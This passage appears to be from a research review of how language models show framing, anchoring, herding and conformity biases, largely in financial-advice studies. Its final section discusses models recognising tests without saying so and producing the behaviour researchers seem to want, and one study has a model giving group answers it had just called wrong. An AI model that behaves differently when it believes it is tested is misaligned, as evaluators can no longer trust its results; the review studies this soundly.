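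The discrepancy affects how far the results generalise. Twenty-five questions would leave two or three per bias, too few to distinguish a bias from the peculiarities of one scenario. The larger number would be similar to that in *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which uses 220 scenarios for eight biases. The 45 models it tests gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of instances. These percentages are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who count changes between paired prompts.

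One of the pairs in *Artificially Biased Intelligence* describes a bond as having either a 90 percent chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or a 10 percent chance of losing it. Models were much more likely to recommend the bond when the wording was positive. CFA Institute likewise found that models evaluated the same investment data differently depending on whether it was worded positively or negatively, especially for drawdown performance (how far an investment falls from its peak) and client retention. In another test, the researchers gave models the information needed to value a share and found that adding its price from a year earlier, 50 dollars, influenced the valuation. Schmitt reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether the old price moved valuations by a few cents or several dollars.

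Newer models were less susceptible to framing and anchoring but showed much stronger loss aversion. This partly matches the finding by Bini and colleagues that larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers about beliefs and more human-like answers about preferences. Anchoring mainly concerns beliefs and loss aversion concerns preferences, so both results fit this pattern. The framing result does not fit, because framing also concerns preferences but its effect became weaker.

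The loss-aversion result also needs a different kind of evidence from the bond result. Sirmans describes a question that made the models weigh downside against upside risk, which are two different facts about an investment, whereas the two bond prompts state the same fact in different ways. A model that reacts more strongly to the downside might be loss averse or just risk averse.

### Whether gain and loss prompts are equivalent

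The two versions in the bond pair are logically equivalent, as are those in the startup pair. A bond either keeps its investment-grade rating over a given period or loses it, so a 90 percent chance of keeping it implies a 10 percent chance of losing it. Two annotators also checked every FrameBench-HPS scenario for differences in facts or emotive language between the gain and loss versions.

Readers may nonetheless understand the numbers differently. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) cites experiments by psychologist David Mandel on the "Asian disease problem", a choice between two programmes for fighting an epidemic whose outcomes are described as either lives saved or deaths. The framing effect largely disappeared once Mandel accounted for how people interpret the numbers in each context.

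Suppose a reader takes "a 60 percent chance" to mean at least 60 percent. The gain prompt then puts the startup's chance of success at 60 percent or more. If the same reader takes the 40 percent chance of no success to mean at least 40 percent, the loss prompt puts the chance of success at 60 percent or less. Giving more favourable advice after the gain prompt would then be correct. The standard form rules out this reading, because chances of at least 60 and at least 40 percent can add up to 100 only if they are exactly 60 and 40. The standard form's success therefore doesn't show whether the models reacted irrationally to the wording or read the two prompts as giving different odds. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* includes a purely mathematical version of its decision, which leaves much less room for differences in interpretation.

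The choice of wording can also reveal something about the speaker, who in FrameBench-HPS is the person seeking advice. Someone who mentions the 40 percent chance that an investment won't work out is plausibly more worried than someone who mentions the 60 percent chance that it will, and a client's worry is a legitimate reason for cautious advice. This could also help explain why the risk shift was largest at low chances of success, since a user who describes a plan as having a 20 percent chance of working, rather than an 80 percent chance of failing, sounds keen on it.

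The bond prompts allow a similar inference. An analyst who writes about a 10 percent chance of losing the rating may be warning readers, particularly if most similar bonds are safer. If both prompts gave the average downgrade rate for similar bonds, the wording could convey much less about relative risk. Zhang and colleagues did not tell the models that the wording was random, so they have shown that their pairs are logically equivalent but not that they are information equivalent. Either way, the inconsistency is a problem for a business, because two customers facing the same odds may receive different advice.

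### When an old share price is relevant

Sirmans calls the 50-dollar share price irrelevant because it is a year old. The price is irrelevant if the rest of the prompt determines the value exactly, for instance by stating every future payment to shareholders and the rate for converting them into today's money. But most valuations involve guesses about growth and risk, and last year's price is then somewhat informative because it reflects what other investors believed the company was worth.

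Bayes' law gives the weight that the old price deserves. Suppose that the company's accounts suggest a value of 40 dollars with a standard error of 8, and that last year's price is an unbiased guide to today's value with a standard error of 16. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, then:

weight on old price = (1/16²) / (1/8² + 1/16²) = 0.2

best estimate = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42 dollars

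A model that raises its valuation from 40 to 42 dollars after seeing the old price has reasoned correctly, while one that raises it to 47 has given that price too much weight. A test that checks only whether the valuation moved would label both as anchored. A study therefore needs to report the effect size and how much uncertainty the rest of the prompt leaves. If the prompt also gave today's market price, the old price would deserve much less weight.

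In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict stock returns over short horizons. The returns of individual shares tend to reverse over such periods, but the models expected trends to continue. Past performance is useful for these forecasts, so the mistake lies in how the models use it.

Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting a share's history, and forecasts were more pessimistic when the models were given prices instead of returns. This pair is easier to interpret than the bond pair because anyone can calculate the returns from the prices, and neither format contains words such as "lose". The price format also shows the price level, but that should matter little for a percentage return.

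### Images with no bearing on the investment

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) used a detail that really was irrelevant. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a bond that always pays 3 dollars and a stock that either pays 10 dollars or loses 10. A good stock pays out 75 percent of the time and a bad one 25 percent. The models weren't told which type they had, but they were given the stock's result after every choice and could learn from it.

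If q is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5. This exceeds the bond's 3 dollars only when q is above 0.8. Each win multiplies the odds of a good stock by three, and each loss divides them by three. If both types are equally likely at first, q is 0.75 when wins lead by one and 0.9 when they lead by two. A model that maximises its expected payoff should therefore choose the stock only when wins lead by at least two, and the two expected payoffs are never equal. A cautious model could require a larger lead, but its choice should still depend only on the stock's record.

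Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a randomly selected image, such as a successful marriage proposal or a sports team in defeat, and asked what past events it brought to mind. Zheng told the model that the image had nothing to do with the investment, but the share of stock choices was still 16.8 percentage points higher after positive images than after negative ones. The probabilities the models reported after seeing the stock's result barely changed with the image and stayed close to those given by Bayes' law.

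Because the images were random and the models had information that they were unrelated, a sensible inference about the stock cannot explain the effect. The bond and share-price tests do not rule out that explanation. However, the image may have affected choices indirectly, through the associations that each model first wrote down and that remained in the conversation when it chose. Once Zheng controlled for how positive this text was, the image no longer had a statistically significant effect of its own. The stability of the stated probabilities depended on the order of the tasks, since both probabilities and choices shifted when Zheng asked for the probability straight after the image. The GPT-5 models were less affected than the older ones.

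### A larger effect in a survival vote

The biggest wording effect comes from outside finance. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models from 11 families to vote for A or B under two descriptions of the same rules. In the first prompt, choosing A guarantees survival, and choosing B means death if fewer than half of all people choose B. In the second, people who choose B die if most people choose A, and everyone survives if most choose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times.

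The share choosing B rose from 4.3 percent under the first prompt to 68.8 percent under the second. The Mistral models went from 0 to 100 percent, while the DeepSeek models went only from 25 to 35 percent, which was not statistically significant. As in FrameBench-HPS, nearly every kind of model moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. The two sets of results appear to conflict on the size of the effect, since most answers switched here and almost none did in FrameBench-HPS.

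One reason is that Wang and Zhang instructed the models to answer only "A" or "B", so "uncertain" was not an allowed answer. Another is that the two prompts differ in much more than gain or loss wording. Wang and Zhang call them logically equivalent, and the outcomes do match except in an exact tie, which the second prompt does not cover. But only the first prompt states that every living human must vote, and only the first states that people who choose A will survive, which readers of the second have to infer.

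The wording can also give a good reason to vote differently, because the outcome depends on other voters. Someone who cares only about their own survival should choose A under both prompts. Someone who also wants to protect others might choose B if enough people are likely to join in. A prompt that mentions everyone surviving makes B the more obvious choice for all who read it, and therefore safer. If the models had been the whole electorate, the B-voters would have died under the first prompt and survived under the second. By contrast, the bond's chance of a downgrade doesn't depend on how other readers interpret the sentence.

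Reasoning appeared to weaken the effect, but this depends on the scale.

| | Chose B, first prompt | Chose B, second prompt | Effect in points | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without visible reasoning | 5.4% | 81.1% | 75.7 | 4.3 |
| With visible reasoning | 0.3% | 25.4% | 25.1 | 4.8 |

Models that showed their reasoning chose B less often under both prompts than those that did not. The change in wording shifted their answers only a third as much in percentage points, but slightly more in log-odds. The log-odds figure is uncertain because it depends on a single B answer among 362 under the first prompt. The two groups also contain different mixes of models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

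### What a missing explicit condition leaves open

Wang and Zhang used only implicit cues, and so did the seven-model part of FrameBench-HPS. Such results can show that wording matters, but not how the models would respond if the prompt named the framing effect or warned against it. Two models that change their advice equally often could respond very differently to such a warning.

Small framing effects are also ambiguous. Newer models may be less prone to framing because they treat equivalent facts alike, or because they recognise the bond question as a framing test, as they might recognise the 1979 gambles. Telling the model that the question is a framing test would help to separate these explanations only if it changed the answers.

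Zhang and colleagues tested one explicit cue in their smaller experiment with three models. An instruction before the question told the model to identify the probabilities of success and failure, base its advice on them and the facts rather than on positive or negative phrasing, and point out any missing information. The rate at which the recommendation changed fell from 34.2 to 22.8 percent, an implicit-explicit gap of 11.4 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.6 to 15.2). Unlike the standard form, this instruction left the gain and loss sentences different, so the result concerns the model's sensitivity to wording.

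It is harder to tell which part of the instruction helped. Calculating the missing probability may have given the model the same information as the standard form, or the model may have just followed the request to ignore phrasing. The request to point out missing information could also have made "uncertain" more common under both wordings, which would reduce the number of changes even if the model were still as sensitive to wording. But that cannot easily explain the whole improvement, because the average shift in risk ratings also fell, from 0.36 to 0.15.

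## Experiments that hint at or state someone else's bias or opinion

A prompt can also include another person, such as an investor who has just lost money or an analyst who recommends a share. The researcher can state that person's bias or opinion, or only hint at it. Liu and colleagues compared these two approaches most directly, using the MFMD-Scen benchmark. They asked 22 models whether financial claims were true or false, first without context and then from the point of view of a particular investor.

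### Investor profiles with a stated or suggested bias

The profiles combine three roles (retail investor, finance professional and company owner) with five biases: overconfidence, loss aversion, herding, anchoring and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs). Each of the 15 combinations has an explicit and an implicit version. The explicit profile of a loss-averse retail investor reads, "You are a retail investor who hates loss, you suffered a loss last week." The implicit profile introduces a retail investor, continues with "Just last week, you sold an investment at a loss," and adds that "the experience still weighs on your mind," but it mentions no general attitude to losses.

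Liu and colleagues took 144 claims from the fact-checking website Snopes, of which 23 are true and 121 false. They define a model's bias under a profile as the change in its F1 score:

bias = |F1 with the profile − F1 without it|

F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, separately for true and false claims. For true claims it equals 2H / (2H + A + M), where H is the number of true claims that the model calls true, A is the number of false claims that it calls true, and M is the number of true claims that it misses. Averaged over the 22 models and five biases, the English results were:

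| Role | True claims, implicit | True claims, explicit | False claims, implicit | False claims, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail investor | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| Professional | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Company owner | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The stated biases moved judgments on true claims slightly less than the suggested ones did, and there was hardly any difference on false claims. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bias has limited influence when the prompt states it directly, and that models handle it less well when they must infer it from context. In Chinese and Greek, the stated biases also had a smaller average effect on true claims in five of six comparisons. But these are translations of the same 144 claims, so they add less support than new claims would.

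### How small the difference is

With only 23 true claims, one changed answer on a true claim moves recall, the share of true claims that a model recognises, by more than 4 percentage points. If a model recognises 10 of the 23 and wrongly calls 8 false claims true, its F1 is 20 / (20 + 8 + 13) = 0.488, almost exactly the models' average without a profile. Recognising one more true claim raises it to 0.524. The average gap in F1 between implicit and explicit profiles is 0.010, less than a third of that increase.

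Averaging over many models can reveal effects smaller than one answer per model. But all 22 models judged the same 23 true claims, so their results are not independent, and a few unusual claims could have produced the whole gap.

Taking absolute differences causes another problem, because random changes then count as bias. If a profile only nudged borderline answers at random, so that F1 changed by zero on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula would still report an average bias of about 0.08. The signed averages, in which gains and losses in F1 cancel out, give a different picture:

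| Role | Implicit, signed change | Explicit, signed change |
|---|---|---|
| Retail investor | −0.081 | −0.057 |
| Professional | −0.049 | −0.045 |
| Company owner | −0.068 | −0.067 |

Both kinds of profile made models worse at recognising true claims, by almost the same amount for two of the three roles. Because the bias formula uses absolute differences, it can give two profiles the same score even when they have opposite effects. For example, if F1 is 0.50 without a profile, 0.40 with the narrative and 0.60 with the stated bias, the formula gives a bias of 0.10 for both profiles.

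The overall result also depends on two of the five biases. On average across the roles, the implicit profiles had larger effects than the explicit ones for herding (0.179 against 0.132) and anchoring (0.138 against 0.104). The two types of profile had nearly equal effects for overconfidence and confirmation bias. For loss aversion, the explicit profile had the larger effect in all three roles (0.116 against 0.092 on average). The explicit profile moved judgments more in 8 of the 15 pairs.

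### What the profiles have in common and where they differ

The largest gap, 0.214 against 0.133, came from the herding profiles for retail investors. The 21-word explicit profile describes someone who easily follows others and sees many people discussing a stock online. The 39-word implicit profile describes someone who followed friends into an investment they knew little about, made a profit, and now sees the same friends buying into another company. The investor's lack of knowledge, the earlier profit or the friends' new investment could each make a model warier of financial claims, so the gap may have little to do with whether the prompt states the bias.

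Other pairs barely differ in wording. For confirmation bias, the explicit company owner is "managing" a stable but mature business and the implicit one is "overseeing" it. Neither profile mentions confirmation bias, yet their scores were 0.073 and 0.089. This pair is in effect an accidental null test, and swapping one word for a near-synonym produced a larger difference than the average gap between explicit and implicit profiles. Averaging over 15 pairs reduces such noise, but a gap of this size in a single pair is weak evidence of a real effect.

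The model was also judging claims, not making investment decisions. One claim was that Sylvester Stallone turned down a 100-million-dollar endorsement deal with Bud Light, and hating losses is no reason to believe or doubt that. The score therefore measures how much an investor profile disturbs fact-checking, and does not show that the model became loss averse or started herding. Some of the disturbance may be compliance, since the prompts with profiles also told the model to take the profile into account. Effects on investment advice could be quite different, because a client's fear of losses is relevant there. The same caution applies when researchers use such profiles to calibrate simulated investors.

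### Analyst reports with and without a rating

An analyst's opinion is more relevant to an investment decision than an investor's personality. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, averaging about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The first sentence of each report gives the analyst's rating, which they classified as bullish, neutral or bearish. They gave models the original report, the report without its first sentence, or the report with a false rating, and asked for the model's own rating in the same three categories.

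The model labelled GPT-5 in the results, but GPT-5.1 in the description of the experiment, agreed with the analyst 94.6 percent of the time with the rating and 87.4 percent without it. The other 18 models also agreed more often when they had the rating, by 6.1 to 20.7 percentage points. Hu and Zhao call the share of matching answers a "herding score".

However, a high score alone is not evidence of herding. Analysts rated 72 percent of the companies bullish and 26 of the 8,868 bearish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would agree with them 72 percent of the time. The model also receives the same evidence as the analyst and may reach the same conclusion independently.

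Removing the first sentence doesn't remove the analyst's opinion. A report on Bank of America still says that the recent share price "undervalues the franchise" and still gives a target price of 30 dollars. The experiment therefore compares reports that hint at an opinion with reports that also state it. Stating the opinion raised GPT-5's agreement by 7.2 points out of a possible 12.6. Llama 3, a small open model, rated Bank of America bullish with the "buy" sentence and neutral without it.

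Even this increase could be reasonable. An analyst may know things the report leaves out, so the rating can help settle a close case.

### False ratings and later returns

The false ratings provide a stronger test. In one example, Hu and Zhao changed only the rating in a report on Oracle, from "hold" to "sell". GPT-5 agreed with the false rating in 33.5 percent of reports.

To interpret that figure, one needs to know how often the model would have given the same answer anyway. The false rating always differs from the original, so a model that reads no rating can match the false one only where it disagrees with the analyst. GPT-5 disagreed in 12.6 percent of reports, so the false rating must have raised agreement by at least 20.9 points. The same calculation for other models gives:

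| Model | Disagreed with analyst, no rating given | Agreed with false rating | Minimum increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 60.4% | 39.2 points |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 48.8% | 38.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 12.6% | 33.5% | 20.9 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 35.9% | 15.4 points |
| Gemma-7B | 12.4% | 11.5% | 0 points |

Gemma-7B's agreement with genuine ratings rose by 10 points when the report included them, but the false ratings may not have influenced it at all. It seems to have used a rating mainly when the rest of the report supported it, whereas Mistral-7B often followed a rating that the report contradicted. Testing with genuine ratings alone could not have revealed this difference.

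Hu and Zhao also checked the ratings against share returns over the next 60 trading days, adjusted for market movements. In each year, they labelled the best 30 percent of outcomes bullish, the worst 30 percent bearish and the rest neutral. Analysts were right 33.1 percent of the time. GPT-5 was right 33.0 percent of the time with the rating and 33.6 percent without it.

Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40 percent. Assigning the analysts' ratings at random would have scored about 32.7 percent, so the ratings contained almost no information about returns over this period. Following them therefore did not help the models by this measure. But the prompt did not mention a 60-day horizon, and the analyst's target price for Bank of America in 2020 was based on expected earnings for 2021.

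Deleting every sentence with a strongly subjective word brought accuracy to 32.5–37.7 percent, depending on the model. Hu and Zhao see this as a sign of more independent reasoning. A simpler possibility is that models answer "neutral" more often when opinionated sentences are removed, which would raise their scores even if they learned nothing about the shares. No model reached the 40 percent it would have scored by always answering "neutral".

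### Imitating people who may be biased

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, compared models with people who had faced the same decisions. They recruited 1,648 people to chat with a bot that asked either simple yes-or-no questions or mentally demanding ones. Each person then made one of six decisions. Three of these tested framing, and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. The models received each person's demographic details and conversation and answered in that person's place.

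The plainest prompt said only that the model was a participant in a research study. The most explicit prompt told it to act as a human, to "be highly susceptible to cognitive biases" such as framing and status quo bias, and to rely on intuition. The table gives the results for people and GPT-4.1, averaged over the simple and demanding conversations. The effect size is Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages on a scale from 0 to about 3.14.

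| Choice | People | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment (status quo) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 2.76 |
| Restaurant distance in miles or minutes (framing) | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Budget allocation (status quo) | 0.79 | 1.20 | 2.78 |
| Public transport or car (framing) | 0.40 | 2.10 | 0.55 |
| Risky or certain plan (framing) | 0.47 | 2.11 | 0.75 |
| College job offer (status quo) | 0.52 | 2.77 | 2.41 |

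In the investment problem, people and GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt both showed almost no status quo bias. When the prompt asked for bias, GPT-4.1's answers depended almost entirely on which investment was the existing one (h = 2.76, equivalent to a rise from 0 to about 96 percent). People showed no statistically significant bias in six of the 12 tests, which covered six choices in two kinds of conversation. GPT-4.1 showed significant bias in three of those six tests with the plain prompt and in five with the explicit prompt.

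Explicit prompts do not always exaggerate bias. In two of the framing problems, the explicit prompt cut GPT-4.1's effect by well over half and brought it much closer to the human one. Results also differed between models. GPT-5 matched humans on whether a bias was present in 4 of the 12 tests with the plain prompt and in 8 with the explicit one.

The explicit prompt asks the model to imitate biased people, so the results show more about the model's idea of such people than about its own tendencies. That idea seems fairly generic, because GPT-4.1 predicted individual choices about as accurately when Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text. They also acknowledge that the models may be matching patterns from widely published versions of these problems. The explicit prompt also told the model to be human and intuitive, so naming the biases may not have caused the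 whole change.

### Biased messages earlier in a conversation

A user can also reveal a bias in conversation without telling the model to adopt it. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested how this affects eight models from 2024, using general decision scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The models made each decision with no earlier user message, after a neutral message, or after a message that expressed one of nine biases. Three models, including one of the eight tested, checked that the bias was recognisable. The test covered 24,300 combinations of a scenario and a biased message.

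The neutral message separates two effects that most studies combine. The presence effect is the change from no message to a neutral one, and the content effect is the change from a neutral message to a biased one. Bias scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows for four of the models:

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
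| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A neutral message raised the bias score in seven of the eight models. Compared with a neutral message, a biased one lowered the score significantly in five models and raised it significantly only in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the neutral messages for comparison, biased users would have appeared to make Llama-3.1-8B more biased, although a neutral message had a larger effect.

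The models did not simply copy the bias expressed in the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, a message that expressed the bias under test changed the score by −0.020, and a message that expressed a different bias changed it by −0.026. The difference was not statistically significant, and the other models showed no such copying either.

Weerasekara and colleagues attribute the reductions to "explicitly stated bias cues" that trigger safety training. Their experiment cannot establish this because it compares biased messages with neutral ones, rather than stated biases with hinted ones. A jury can recognise a bias that the user never names. The scores are also absolute values, so a message that only makes answers more erratic can appear to increase bias, which is a particular concern for the presence effect.

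MFMD-Scen has no equivalent of the neutral message. A profile containing only "You are a retail investor" would have shown how much of each change came from adding any profile at all. Since that part may be the same whether the bias is stated or suggested, the true contrast between the two could be larger or smaller than reported.

### Why stated cues have larger effects in some studies than in others

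Stating a bias or opinion slightly reduced its effect in MFMD-Scen, increased it in *Fin-Bias*, and either reduced or increased it in the conversational study, depending on the choice. These results do not contradict each other, because the explicit cues served different purposes.

In MFMD-Scen, the statement replaces a story, and a vivid story about profitable tips from friends can easily outweigh a short sentence about following others. In *Fin-Bias*, the rating is added to a report that already hints at it. Because the report and the rating point in the same direction, adding the rating was likely to raise agreement.

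The cues also differ in how directly they suggest an answer. "Bullish" is both an analyst's opinion and one of the three answers the model can give, so the model can repeat it. "Hates loss" suggests neither "true" nor "false". The instruction to show status quo bias is closer to the analyst's rating, because the prompt identifies the current option and the model only has to choose it. An instruction to be susceptible to framing is harder to follow, because the model reads only one wording at a time and has to guess which option that wording is supposed to favour. This could help explain why the explicit prompt greatly increased GPT-4.1's status quo bias in the investment problem but reduced its framing effect in the choice between a risky and a certain plan.

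In the conversational study, the explicit prompt increased the three effects that were smallest under the plain prompt and reduced the three that were largest. Ceiling and floor effects may explain part of this. Six problems are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern means that the direction of a gap can depend on which problems the researcher chooses.

A fairer comparison would use stated and hinted cues of equal strength, along with a neutral description of the same length. The jury method of Weerasekara and colleagues could help match the cues. Judges could rate how strongly each description conveys the bias, and the researcher could keep only pairs with matching ratings. If the stated version still had a smaller effect on investment decisions, the way the prompt conveyed the bias would be a much more plausible cause.

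## Experiments that tell the model which bias is being tested

Telling the model that it is in a study of loss aversion adds no facts about the client or the investment, whereas describing the client as loss-averse does. If the model's answer changes when it is told about the study, the change may therefore come from what it learned about such studies in training.

Contamination means that a test, or its expected results, appeared in a model's training data. To separate the effect of contamination from that of the label, Bose built PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models.

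### One item in twelve versions

One example of this design adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, which asked people which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants went along with the group. In the model's version, five scripted participants write the same wrong answer into a shared transcript, and the model answers last.

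Bose varied the framing of the prompt, the task and the model's persona. The prompt either told the model that it was a participant in a replication of the Asch experiment (the named condition) or presented a routine group task (the blind condition). The task was either the textbook one with lines or a new one with invented strings of symbols. The model had no persona, an agreeable one ("values group harmony highly") or a sceptical one ("comfortable disagreeing with others").

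Bose ran each of the resulting 12 versions with 20 random seeds and several items. Seven experiments produced 41,904 trials, but Bose set two experiments aside. In one, the persona determined nearly every answer. In the other, Bose asked the model to estimate how many others shared its preference, but the "others" were further samples from the same model, which mostly matched each other.

The table shows how gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, responded without a persona in four of the remaining five experiments. Conformity is the share of trials in which the model repeated the group's wrong answer. For anchoring, 0 means the anchor had no influence and 1 means the estimate moved all the way to it. The framing and sunk cost figures are differences between shares of answers.

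| Effect | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | New content, blind | New content, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.000 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.392 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.787 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 1.010 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

### Conformity in one model out of three

On the textbook task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in the blind condition. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed the group in 83.3 percent of trials, more than twice the human rate. The implicit-explicit gap is −83 points on this task and −39 points on the new task.

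When the model went along with the group, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. Such explanations don't show how a model reached its answer, but they make it unlikely that the model simply misjudged the lines.

Two of Meta's Llama models conformed in less than 1 percent of trials in every condition without a persona. When the prompt included the agreeable persona and named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46.2 percent of textbook trials but only 3.8 percent of trials with new content. Bose takes this as a sign that the model was recalling the specific experiment. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent, which Bose interprets as a more general tendency to conform.

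Part of that contrast is a ceiling effect. In log-odds, the new content lowered gpt-oss-120B's conformity by 1.6 with the agreeable persona and by 2.0 without one, so familiar content mattered in both cases. Llama's conformity still fell more, by 3.1. But the Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbol task when they answered alone, so the two tasks were not equally difficult for every model.

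### Anchoring on known and invented quantities

Anchoring is closer to what analysts do when they value a company. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B's median anchoring index was zero for every combination of label and persona. On invented quantities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model gave answers close to the anchor. Naming the test raised the index by at most 0.08.

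We can learn little about a typical valuation from either result. Relying on the anchor can be reasonable when it is the only clue, and ignoring it is reasonable when the model knows the answer. An analyst usually has some other evidence but does not know the answer, and Bose has not yet tested questions of that kind.

A median index of zero could also hide the anchor's influence on almost half of the items. Bose chose the median partly because 3 to 4 percent of the estimates for invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor and would have distorted an average.

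Announcing a study on anchoring bias did not lead the model to distort facts it knew, but announcing the Asch experiment led it to give answers it had just identified as wrong.

### Framing and sunk costs

The textbook framing task is a choice between two responses to a disease outbreak, and the new task concerns fictional logistics failures. In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B almost always took the sure option, whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the model still took the sure gain in 99.4 percent of textbook trials but took the sure loss in only 37.5 percent. Naming the experiment therefore changed the model's choices almost entirely by making it gamble more often when the outcomes were worded as losses.

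The effect was larger on the new content (0.787 against 0.619). A model reciting the published percentages should have shown a smaller effect on the new content. Bose therefore rules out recall of the specific result, but not a learned response to framing experiments in general.

The evidence that the effect is larger on new content is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The comparison used only one textbook scenario and one new one, so the increase could come from the topic rather than its novelty. The increase also disappeared with the agreeable persona, for which the effect was 0.562 on the textbook scenario and 0.537 on the new one.

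With the sceptical persona, the model showed a reversed framing effect when the experiment was named, of −0.319 on the textbook scenario and −0.456 on the new one. The persona's comfort with disagreement does not obviously explain why the model would take risks with gains and avoid them with losses. The model may have inferred what a framing study should find and done the opposite. This cannot fully explain the reversal, because the new scenario already produced an effect of −0.144 in the blind condition.

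Sunk costs made no difference in nine of the 12 versions, and in the other three the difference was at most three answers in 160. Bose notes that Pagliaro's tests of eight other models also found weak or negligible sunk cost effects, so the result probably isn't specific to gpt-oss-120B. But Bose's scenarios state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective. This makes the answer so clear that the model probably chose to stop nearly every time, which would hide a modest effect. An investor deciding whether to keep a falling share rarely has such clear information.

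### What naming the experiment might do

Bose does not claim that the model recognised the experiments. The experiment's name may instead act as an instruction, since "conformity experiment" suggests what participants should do. The model may also be following a general script, or changing its behaviour because it has learned that it is being tested.

The last explanation is incomplete on its own. If knowing about a test were enough to make gpt-oss-120B behave the way textbooks say participants do, naming the experiment should also have produced anchoring on known facts and a sunk cost effect. The instruction account also doesn't by itself explain why the model obeyed the name in the line task, where the right answer was obvious, but not in the sunk cost task.

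Unlike the blind prompt, the named prompt also gives the model the role of a participant in an experiment, and a participant in a replication might well try to replicate the result. A third prompt could say "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" without identifying the experiment. If conformity rose just as much with this prompt, the role would matter more than the name.

The wrong-label test that Bose proposes could help separate these explanations. If the prompt for the line task announced a study on anchoring bias and the model still followed the group, naming the Asch experiment would not be necessary for the effect. The reverse test would announce the Asch experiment before an ordinary valuation question that includes an irrelevant number. If estimates then moved towards that number, the name would be acting as a general instruction to go along with whatever the prompt suggests.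 Without these controls, the results show that naming an experiment can change behaviour, but not why.

Naming a test can change how often a model refuses to answer, and therefore which answers a researcher can analyse. In the fifth experiment, gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between its own group and another. Without a persona, it refused in 14.4 percent of blind trials and 23.8 percent of named ones when the groups came from the textbook version. For invented groups, naming the study reduced refusals from 19.4 to 10.0 percent. Bose's software initially recorded these refusals as formatting errors because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes. Researchers studying investment advice could make a similar mistake if they discarded replies in which the model declined to recommend anything.

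Bose tested conformity on three models but tested the other four effects only on gpt-oss-120B, through one provider and at one temperature. The Llama results show that a label that greatly changes one model's answers can leave another's unchanged. None of the tasks was an investment decision, also, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to how a newer model would make decisions about bonds or shares.

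### Whether models notice tests that nobody has named

A blind condition works only if the model does not identify the test without being told. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Of these, recent evidence is strongest for recognition.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Because the study asked the question outright, it measures what models can detect, not how often they consider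 the question unprompted.

A model's internal activity may also distinguish tests from real use when its output gives no sign of this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign of this awareness. A researcher who searches the replies for phrases like "this seems to be a test" would miss most cases where the internal signal is present. However, the signal may partly reflect topic or style, which also differ between benchmark questions and everyday conversations.

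Telling a model that it is talking to real users does not solve the problem. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, found that models given this instruction still classified 15 to 55 percent of prompts as tests. Text written in the style of AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the share by 13 to 27 percentage points. Models may similarly recognise a carefully specified choice between a sure payment and a gamble as a test. Baek and colleagues suggest that models sometimes produce the behaviour researchers seem to want, which would also fit gpt-oss-120B's conformity in the named condition.

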